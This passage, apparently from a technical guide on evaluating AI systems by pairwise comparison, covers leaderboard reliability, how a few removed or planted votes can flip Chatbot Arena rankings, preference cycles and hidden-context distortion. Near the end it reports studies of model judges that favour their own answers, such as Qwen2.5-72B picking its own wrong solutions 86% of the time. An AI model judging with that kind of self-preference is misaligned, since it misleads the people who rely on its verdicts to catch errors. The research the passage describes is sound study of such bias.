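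The reliability coefficient depends on how much the items differ. If an evaluator compares only the better systems, with the same precision, and the variance of their scores is 0.4, reliability falls to (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.5. Adding a few much weaker systems to a leaderboard would raise its reliability without making it easier to tell the top two apart.

A reliability of 0.8 also leaves a wide margin of error on individual scores. A mean squared error of 0.2 corresponds to a standard error of 0.45 on the Bradley–Terry scale, or 78 Elo points, so the 95% interval for a typical score extends about 150 points in each direction. That may be precise enough to sort essays into broad grades, but far too imprecise to rank neighbouring models on a leaderboard when they differ by a few points.

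The two measures usually give similar results. *Scale Separation Reliability*, a 2018 paper by San Verhavert and colleagues, compared them in 26 assessments and concluded that scale separation was quite a good estimate of the split-half correlation. Kinnear and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between them, with some large exceptions. In one study with nine novice judges, scale separation reliability was 0.76 and split-halves reliability only 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for a scale separation reliability of at least 0.8, because 32 of the 35 sets that exceeded 0.8 on half their data had a split-halves reliability above 0.7.

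The number of comparisons needed depends mostly on how often each item must appear. In a 2019 analysis of 49 assessments, which Kinnear and colleagues discuss, Verhavert and colleagues found that each item needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison involves two items, so 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons for 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues suggest about 20 appearances per item, or 1,000 comparisons for 100 essays.

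Three of the studies, in which members of the public tasted coffee, ice cream or pizza, stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. People's tastes in food differ, which tends to bring the average scores close together. The same could happen with AI systems whose styles appeal to different users.

### When the software chooses the pairs

These guidelines apply to pairs chosen without regard to earlier results. Adaptive software instead uses earlier verdicts to pair items that seem closely matched, because comparing an excellent essay with a dreadful one reveals little. Its advocates reported very high reliability from relatively few comparisons.

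*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) uses simulations to show that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate scale separation reliability. It can produce values above 0.8 from random verdicts, when the true reliability is zero.

A likely reason is that the software treats early luck as quality. Suppose every verdict is a coin flip. The software pairs essays that win their first two comparisons with other early winners, and early losers with other losers. An early winner that wins again gets a higher score because its opponent was also rated as strong. The scores spread apart, and the software rarely pairs a "strong" essay with a "weak" one, which is the comparison that would show there is no difference.

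Bramley and Sylvia Vitello later tested this with real judges and essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97. They then estimated the inflation by having judges compare every essay in a subset with every other, and the corrected figure was 0.84. A non-adaptive study gave 0.72, yet its scores correlated slightly better with other measures of the pupils' work. These results cast doubt on the 0.97 that Whitehouse and Pollitt reported for geography essays, also with adaptive pairing.

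According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), these concerns led one provider, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive, and another, No More Marking, to stop investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. Evaluators of AI systems who choose pairs adaptively can test their procedure by replacing the verdicts with coin flips. If the resulting reliability coefficient is well above zero, the coefficient from the real verdicts is also likely to be too high.

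### Intervals and shared ranks

A leaderboard usually needs an interval for each system, because a single reliability figure can't show which neighbouring systems are distinguishable. LMArena ranks models by score, but it also publishes an approximate ranking based on the ends of bootstrap confidence intervals (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). Arena has calculated a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose lower limit is above that model's upper limit. The table applies this rule to three imaginary models.

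| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1492 to 1508 | 1 |
| B | 1492 | 1484 to 1500 | 1 |
| C | 1481 | 1474 to 1488 | 2 |

B's interval overlaps those of A and C, so B shares first place with A, and C ranks second even though A and B both have higher scores. Models that share a rank may still differ in quality, because a shared rank means only that the votes have not separated them by this rule.

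The rule is also conservative. B leads C by 11 points, and if the errors in their scores are independent, the 95% interval for the lead is about 0.4 to 21.6. That interval excludes zero, even though the two models' own intervals overlap. An evaluator choosing between two systems should therefore calculate an interval for the difference between them. A bootstrap makes this easy because the computer can subtract one score from the other in each round.

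Comparing every pair on a leaderboard can turn up chance differences. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still show about nine or ten differences. *evalci* includes standard corrections for this, which require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

Random variation in the judge's verdicts adds to the uncertainty. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of AI, had GPT-4o mini score the same outputs ten times. The resulting intervals were about as wide as the typical gaps between neighbouring models, so *MÖVE* recommends reading its ranks as broad tiers. It used direct scores, but the same advice applies to pairwise comparisons.

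### Changing a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change a ranking. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

Removing two of the 57,477 human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to change the top-ranked model. The two leading models were preview versions of GPT-4, and in both removed votes one of them had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. On MT-Bench, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

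In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the method by adding and reversing votes as well as removing them. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the top model.

| Votes | Total | Removed (Huang, Shen and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
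|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, model judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| WebDev Arena (web development) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The two counts of removed votes differ because these searches find a set of votes whose removal changes the result, but not necessarily the smallest such set. The figure of 179 is clearly too high, since reversing one vote has about the same effect as removing two. A large count from such a search is therefore weaker evidence that a result is stable than a small count is that it is fragile.

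These are also worst cases. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made up to 30 random changes to the Arena votes, the overall ranking barely changed. Reversing the order of two models also takes more votes if their confidence intervals must not overlap afterward, about 13 times as many on average across the datasets. For example, removing two votes reversed the scores of the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 19 to put the lower model's whole interval above the other's.

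The number of votes that must be removed to change the result mainly reflects how close two models are. If an election is won by two votes, removing three of the winner's votes changes the result, even if the count was perfect. Huang, Shen and colleagues credit MT-Bench's stability partly to its expert judges and carefully written prompts. But MT-Bench also compares only six models, so its leader may simply be further ahead.

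A ranking can also be statistically secure and still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose A beats B in 502,000 of a million independent votes. A's lead is four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, yet removing 4,001 of A's wins, or 0.4% of all votes, would put B ahead. The confidence interval accounts only for chance, so the number of votes that must be removed is a separate measure of how much bad data, such as careless or planted votes, could reverse the ranking.

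An evaluator can read the most influential votes, as Huang, Shen and colleagues did, to spot likely mistakes. Deleting them only because they are inconvenient would bias the result, since equally odd votes in the other direction would remain.

Removing a whole model can disrupt a ranking more than removing scattered votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model in the Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. A site that retires an old model and discards its votes could cause similar changes.

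### Consistent and wrong

A judge can do well on all these checks and still be wrong. Of the 16 judges that *Reliability without Validity* tested for consistency, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. But its share of verdicts for the first answer was 19 percentage points from an even split, and its kappa with the correct labels on JudgeBench was only 0.289.

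Swapping the order of the answers would expose a judge's position bias, but not a habit of always picking the longer answer. A judge with that habit gives the same verdict every time, and a second copy of it agrees with a kappa of 1. If assistant A writes the longer answer on 950 of 1,000 prompts, A wins 95% of the comparisons, with a confidence interval of about 94% to 96%. An evaluator would have to remove 901 of A's wins to put assistant B ahead. All of these figures would be the same even if the longer answers were worse.

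## Testing whether one ranking fits: cycles and disagreeing judges

A judge who always picks the longer answer produces verdicts that fit a ranking, because if A's answer is longer than B's and B's is longer than C's, A's is also longer than C's. But if judges usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits their verdicts, because every order of the three contradicts at least one of those results.

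### Degrees of transitivity

A preference is transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Because verdicts vary from one comparison to the next, psychologists apply this requirement to the underlying win rates and call it stochastic transitivity. The table shows what each version, from weakest to strongest, requires of A's win rate against C if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time.

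| Condition | A's win rate against C must be | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the two win rates | At least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the two | At least 70% |
| Bradley–Terry | The rate obtained by multiplying the odds | Exactly 77.8% |

If weak transitivity fails, there is a cycle. If only strong transitivity fails, the head-to-head results still give a clear order, but ranking by win rate against a baseline can give a different one, depending on the baseline. Suppose A beats B head to head, A beats C 65% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. An evaluator who compares A and B only with C will rank B first. When strong transitivity holds, every baseline gives the same order.

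Verdicts can satisfy all three conditions and still not fit Bradley–Terry. In an earlier example, pooling careful judges with coin-flippers gave win rates of 70%, 70% and 74%. The order is clear, and only the sizes of the gaps don't fit the model.

### Where cycles come from

A single judge can produce a cycle by switching criteria. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people five gambles, ranging in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. He showed each chance as a shaded part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay, and people tended to pick the larger prize. The difference in chance between the first and last gambles was obvious, and there they tended to pick the likelier one. Tversky tested eight people who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session.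 Each compared every pair 20 times, and he reported that most of them chose in a cycle.

Someone judging AI answers could do the same. Suppose answers A, B and C contain one, two and three small errors, and each is better written than the one before. A judge who overlooks a difference of one error will prefer B to A and C to B for their style. But the same judge may prefer A to C, because two extra errors are harder to miss.

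Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober disputed this kind of evidence in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), which reconsiders Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They argued that a person may have a transitive order in mind at every moment, but not always the same one. For example, someone might rank the options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. They would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 67% of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although each one came from a transitive order.

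An evaluator can check whether the win rates rule out this explanation. If a cycle of three options comes from a mixture of transitive orders, its three win rates can't add up to more than 200%, because each order agrees with at most two of the three results. A cycle in which each option beats the next 75% of the time adds up to 225%, so no such mixture could produce it. Using models of this kind, Regenwetter and colleagues found that the data from many of the studies were compatible with transitive preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that an AI model's cycles may also come from pooling several coherent orderings.

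Different judges can also create a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose one judge cares most about accuracy and ranks three answers A, B, C. A second cares most about brevity and ranks them B, C, A. A third cares most about tone and ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each judge is consistent, so asking the same three again would produce the same cycle. So would a single judge who compares answers on all three criteria and picks whichever wins on two.

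The remaining source of cycles is noise. A judge who guesses on all three pairs in a triple is equally likely to give any of eight sets of verdicts. Two of those sets are cycles, so guessing produces a cycle in 25% of triples. Noise can produce nearly as many even when a true ranking exists. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 69% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts, one verdict per pair gives a cycle 22% of the time. Taking the majority of 101 independent verdicts for each pair reduces this to less than 0.1%.

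Repeating the comparisons therefore separates noise from the other two sources. If a cycle remains, the evaluator can check each judge's verdicts separately. A cycle that appears only in the pooled verdicts comes from disagreement between judges.

### Counting cycles

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count cycles in 1940, and Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to model judges. It requires one verdict, or one majority, for every pair of systems. If there are n systems and system i beats s_i of the others, the number of cyclic triples is

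d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum, over all i, of s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The first term counts all the triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one system beats the other two, and s_i(s_i − 1)/2 counts the triples in which system i is the one that does. Subtracting these counts for every system leaves the number of cyclic triples.

Suppose five systems beat 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of the others. They form ten triples. In 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 of these, one system beats the other two, so the remaining two triples are cyclic. The largest possible number of cyclic triples among n systems is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even, which gives five here. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is one minus the actual number of cyclic triples divided by the largest possible number, or 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

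With five systems, a coefficient of 0.6 means two cycles, and coin flips produce two or fewer 47% of the time. They produce none 12% of the time, so even a perfect record is weak evidence that the judge isn't guessing. With six systems, coin flips avoid cycles only 2.2% of the time. For larger sets, the number of cycles under guessing averages a quarter of the number of triples, with a variance of three sixteenths of that number. Twenty systems form 1,140 triples, so guessing gives about 285 cycles with a standard deviation of 15. A judge with fewer than about 255 cycles is almost certainly not guessing.

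Few evaluations compare every pair, but Pokharel and colleagues show that if the evaluator chooses pairs at random, the share of cycles among triples with all three pairs compared is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples.

Doing better than coin flips is a low standard, so before trusting a Bradley–Terry ranking, an evaluator also needs to know whether the verdicts contain more cycles than a true ranking with ordinary noise would produce. To find out, the evaluator simulates verdicts from the fitted scores, using the same number of comparisons for each pair, counts the cycles, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real verdicts contain more cycles than nearly all the simulated sets, a single ranking doesn't fit.

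Pokharel and colleagues report a pattern that isn't good evidence of such a misfit, though it resembles one. Three small open models compared pairs of households waiting for housing and pairs of patients in an emergency department, and the share of triples that were cyclic stayed about constant as the sets grew. In a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced items, that share falls as the list grows, because most triples then contain items that are far apart. But the smaller sets were random samples from the larger ones, so a random triple was equally likely to be cyclic whichever set it came from. The share would therefore have stayed constant however the models had made their choices.

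The comparison of the three judges is more useful. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most consistent between runs on all four, even though Qwen had the most cycles on three of them. A judge that used a new random ranking for each run would have no cycles, so a low count means little unless the ranking also repeats.

### Cycles in model judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how cycles affect a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues took the answers of 20 models to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval and used two OpenAI models, both now several generations old, to judge them in pairs. They ran each comparison four times with each judge, twice in each order. They converted the judge's probabilities for the two answers into a preference between 0 and 1 and averaged it over the four runs.

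They examined four sets of three models in detail. In one count, they treated any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and counted patterns such as "A beats B, B beats C, A ties with C" as violations of transitivity. The other count had no band for ties, so nearly all its violations are full cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, ties included | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties included | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
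|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (close together) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's measured rate of intransitive preferences is ten times higher when ties count. For more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its three preferences flipped when the answers swapped places. Averaging the two orders then gave a score close to 0.5, which counted as a tie. The high rate therefore comes mostly from position bias rather than cyclic preferences.

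The order in which outputs are shown also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. For the three closest models, all its preferences stayed the same after the order was swapped on 217 prompts. Only one of those prompts had a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own criteria are also partly cyclic, since some violations remain when order has no effect. In this set of models, only one prompt supports that conclusion. Asking the judge to reason before choosing made its preferences less dependent on order, but the number of prompts with a cycle rose from 23 to 47.

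Violation rates vary widely among other model judges. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic on average, yet a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. The share of documents is much higher because eight summaries form 56 triples, and a document counts if any one of them is cyclic. But Mistral Small produced 17 cycles on one document, where coin flips would produce 14 on average.

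An average rate hides such cases, so Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting the rate for each document. They also removed the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this did not consistently improve agreement with human rankings. The cycles are more useful for identifying documents that a person should check.

### Baselines and round robins

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when they averaged over all the prompts. When they used a single verdict per prompt in a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

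The choice of baseline still affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as AlpacaEval's fixed baseline, producing 20 rankings. Only 20% of models had the same rank in all of them, and on average 61% kept their rank between any two. Since there were no cycles at this level, the changes must come from failures of strong transitivity or from sampling error, which can easily swap models with nearly equal win rates.

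Their remedy is to compare every model with every other in a round robin, then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with a ranking from Chatbot Arena votes.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fixed baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
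| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

After the length correction, the round robin put about 13 of the 190 pairs of models in a different order from the Arena, compared with 17 for the fixed baseline. Correcting for length helped far more than changing the schedule. The round robin also requires judgments on 190 pairs instead of 19. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons, with almost the same agreement, by matching each new model with about log₂ M opponents close to its current score on a leaderboard of M models.

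The round robin averages each model's results over many opponents, so no single opponent determines the order. This doesn't remove cycles or failures of strong transitivity, and the order still depends on which models are in the pool.

### What the fit does with a cycle

A Bradley–Terry fit returns a score for every system even when the verdicts form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 75 of 100 comparisons. Every system has 100 wins and 100 losses, so all three receive the same score. The fit predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, and a leaderboard would show the three systems as tied.

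Suppose the evaluator compares A with B 300 times instead of 100, with the same 75% result. A has then won 250 of its 400 comparisons, C 100 of 200 and B 150 of 400. The fit puts A first, C 51 Elo points below it, and B another 51 points below C, even though C beat A and B beat C 75% of the time. This order arises only because A and B were compared more often than the other pairs. Extra comparisons of B with C would have put B first instead. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would only narrow the confidence intervals around these scores.

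Listing predicted and observed win rates for each pair exposes the problem. Some models can also represent it. David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed one in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). Besides its score, each system gets a pair of numbers, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B + a₁b₂ − a₂b₁))

The added term changes sign when A and B swap places, so the two win rates still sum to 100%. It can be positive for A against B, B against C and C against A at once. In the 75% cycle, the scores u are equal and the three pairs of numbers are points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1.13. This makes the added term 1.10 at each step of the cycle, which gives odds of 3 to 1. More pairs of numbers can represent more complicated cycles. The general preference model, which Yifan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to reward models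 by computing these numbers from the prompt and the answer.

The extra numbers will also fit noise if there are few verdicts per pair, so the evaluator should check that they improve predictions on held-out verdicts. Even a good fit doesn't settle which system to choose, because no system beats all the others. One option is a maximal lottery, a random mixture of systems that no single system beats on average. In the 75% cycle, it picks each system a third of the time.

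### When judges want different things

Judges can disagree about what is good without producing a cycle. Suppose answer A makes 60% of users better off by 1 unit than answer B does, and makes the other 40% worse off by 10. If each user votes for the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 Elo points. But A leaves users 3.4 units worse off on average than B does (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). No check for position bias, length bias or cycles would reveal this harm.

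*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a realistic version. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' preferences, including whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for the majority but much worse for the students who needed the money.

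They call income in this example "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the verdicts but isn't in the fitted model. They prove that with unlimited data and every pair equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. This is because the fit reproduces each option's total wins, so when every pair is compared equally often, an option with more wins must get a higher score.

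One well-known weakness of the Borda count, a voting rule, is that adding a losing option can change the winner. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B, so A ranks first. B's developer then enters C, a slightly worse version of B that every voter likes less than B. If the 60% rank the three A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, B now ranks first.

| System | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
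|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although A still beats it head to head and nobody has changed their mind. Voters can also exploit the rule by voting against a strong rival of their favourite whenever that rival appears, even when they think the rival is the better answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, when there is hidden context, no method can in general recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone. The order comes out right if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but wrong when a few people care a great deal about one option, as with the grant.

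The judges' instructions can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which judges chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. They then fitted a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single one, and ranked answers by the low end of the range. In the better of two versions, this reduced the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

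### How far the winner can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far a voting rule's choice can fall short of the best option in the worst case. In their model, each person's benefit from an option lies between 0 and 1, and each person votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap in benefit is multiplied by a number β. When β is high, people almost always pick the option that is better for them. The distortion of a voting rule is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of what the rule picks, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means the winner could provide half the average benefit of the best option.

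In this model, the randomness in people's votes carries information about how much they care. With β = 1 in the earlier example, people who gain 1 unit from A vote for it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never do. A then gets 44% of the votes and loses, as it should. But votes carry little information about larger stakes, because people who would lose 100 vote almost the same way as those who would lose 10.

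The proof that some distortion is unavoidable uses a small group that cares a lot about one option. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from option A and nothing from the alternatives. The other 80% get 0.1 from each alternative and nothing from A. The first group votes for A 99% of the time, while the second is nearly indifferent and votes for it 38% of the time. A therefore wins about 50% of its comparisons, and the votes look like those of a population with no preference. Yet A's average benefit is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each alternative. If each person votes only once, collecting more votes cannot show which option is A.

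| β | How often people choose correctly when the gap in benefit is 1 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit on Borda's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because if a person always picks the better option, their choices don't show how much better it is. Maximal lotteries achieve the lowest possible distortion, but Borda does not. For large β, Borda's worst-case distortion is at least about β, which is twice the minimum.

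Gölz and colleagues apply this to Chatbot Arena, whose ranking uses the same kind of fit. In the worst case, the top model's average benefit to users could be lower than another model's by a factor of about β. If some pairs appear more often than others, the factor has no upper limit, and they note that the Arena samples new and highly ranked models more often. These are worst cases, not estimates of what has happened to any leaderboard.

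A test on real preferences suggests much smaller losses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, and measured the benefit directly using other people's ratings. A method based on maximal lotteries had a distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst, meaning that the best single mixture of coffees for that group would have been rated 28% higher. The choice of coffee probably strongly affects fewer minorities than advice about money or medicine does.

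### Remedies and their costs

Reporting results by group is the simplest remedy. In the 60/40 example, separate win rates of 100% and 0% would reveal the conflict. But the evaluator has to record the characteristic that divides the voters, and voters may not want to share their income or health. The win rate for a group that casts a tenth of the votes also has a confidence interval about three times as wide as the full sample's.

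If the system can recognize a user's group, a developer can act on the disagreement instead of only reporting it. Brodkey and colleagues train a single system that gives different groups different answers, even when the groups overlap. In the coffee data, this reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08, where 1 means nothing is lost. Distortion approaches 1 when nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite. The developer must choose the groups in advance, and the guarantee is weakest for the smallest ones.

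Another approach is to model how reliable each judge is, as with the judge sensitivity γ_k described earlier. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use its inverse, σ_k, so a judge with a large σ_k has less influence on the ranking. The method learns each σ_k from the judges' comparisons, without human labels. With eight small open models judging summaries, it raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.494 to 0.505. On dialogue, the correlation rose from 0.585 to 0.599. Judges with more cycles tended to receive less weight; the correlation between a judge's weight and its freedom from cycles was 0.90. The method needs each judge's probabilities for each choice, which Qian and colleagues say limits it to open-weight models.

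This remedy suits judges who want the same thing and differ in skill, but it can do harm when they want different things. All the judges share one set of scores, so if 40% of them consistently rank the options in the opposite order from the rest, the best-fitting σ_k for those judges is very large, as it would be for judges who guessed. The model then gives little weight to the verdicts of the people whom answer A hurts. Separate scores for each judge or group avoid this but need many more verdicts.

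Evaluators can also ask how much better the chosen answer is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that averaging people's numerical ratings recovers the average benefit even with hidden context, provided the ratings measure that benefit. But people use rating scales differently, so one person's three-point gap may mean the same as another's one-point gap, even when each person rates both answers side by side.

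People can also exaggerate. If the 60% who gain 1 unit from answer A report a gain of 10, the average rises from −3.4 to +2, and A wins again. Ratings give more influence to whoever reports the strongest feelings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An evaluator can limit this by asking about consequences that someone else can check, such as whether the advice cost the user money, instead of how strongly the user feels.

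## Biases that repeating the judgment does not reveal

Suppose a judge likes answers that sound confident and treats each of them as slightly better than it is. Let q be an answer's quality, f the feature (1 if the answer sounds confident, 0 if it doesn't) and b the size of the bonus. The judge then chooses as if the answer's quality were q + b·f, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B + b(f_A − f_B)))

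If system A always sounds confident and system B never does, f_A − f_B is 1 in every comparison, and the verdicts depend only on the sum of the quality gap and the bonus. If A wins 75% of the time, that sum is 1.10. All three explanations in the table predict this result.

| Explanation | Quality gap | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A is better, and the judge is unbiased | 1.10 | 0 |
| A and B are equally good | 0 | 1.10 |
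| A is worse, and the judge is strongly biased | −0.50 | 1.60 |

More verdicts from the same judge would give a more precise estimate of the sum of a system's quality and the judge's bonus for confidence, but could not separate the two. Adding more systems doesn't help either if each one is always confident or never confident, because raising the bonus by 0.5 and lowering the quality of every confident system by 0.5 leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged.

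If a system sounds confident on only some prompts, a regression like the one for length and formatting can estimate b, with the same risk of counting an effect of quality as an effect of style.

### Separating the bonus from quality

Reference labels can show how much two outputs differ in quality. If an answer key shows that A and B are equally accurate, and the judge was asked only about accuracy, the judge's preference for A must come from something else. But labels written by people or models may also be biased. Comparing the judge with such labels measures only the difference between the two biases, so a judge that shares the labellers' biases will look unbiased.

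When two versions of an answer differ only in the feature, their quality cancels out of the comparison. If the judge prefers the confident version 60% of the time, b is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Subtracting this from 1.10 leaves a quality gap of 0.69, so A would beat B 67% of the time without the bonus. *Judging the Judges* used controlled pairs to compare markdown with plain prose and found a style preference in all five of its judges.

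A second judge who is known not to care about confidence can also help. If that judge prefers A only 60% of the time, the first judge's bonus for confidence appears to be 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69. However, a second judge who chooses more randomly would also produce a smaller gap. The evaluator can test for this with pairs in which neither answer sounds confident, where the two judges should produce the same gaps if they choose equally randomly. It is harder to establish that the second judge lacks the bias.

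### Models that judge their own answers

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. The judge wrote either all of a system's answers or none of them, so its verdicts alone can't separate the effect of authorship from that of quality. Editing an answer to disguise its author helps little, because the edit usually changes the answer in other ways too.

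Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, looked for self-preference, where a model scores its own outputs higher than others' although human annotators consider them equal. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other text better than chance. Models that became better at recognizing their own text after further training also showed stronger self-preference.

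An Effective Altruism Forum comment on the paper describes how a model could favor its own answers without recognizing them. A model that checks an answer in effect answers the question again. Copies of the same model tend to reach the same answer, so the judge marks it correct. The same would happen if a person marked their own exam a week later. If this is the cause, hiding which model wrote the answer won't remove the bias.

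Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to separate deserved self-preference from harmful self-preference. Eleven models compared their own answers with answers from seven fixed opponents on mathematics, factual questions and programming. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

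When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem in these pairs, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was rarely wrong. If its answer is the wrong one in 40 of 1,000 such pairs, choosing it 86% of the time produces only about 34 bad verdicts. An evaluator might tolerate that when ranking systems by average accuracy, but not when relying on the judge to catch the model's own mistakes, because it misses most of them.

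### How much is only poor judging

A judge that can't solve a problem may choose almost at random between a right and a wrong answer. If the wrong answer is its own, it will then choose it about half the time, even without favouring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They measured self-preference as the extra probability that the judge gave to its own answer over the other model's.

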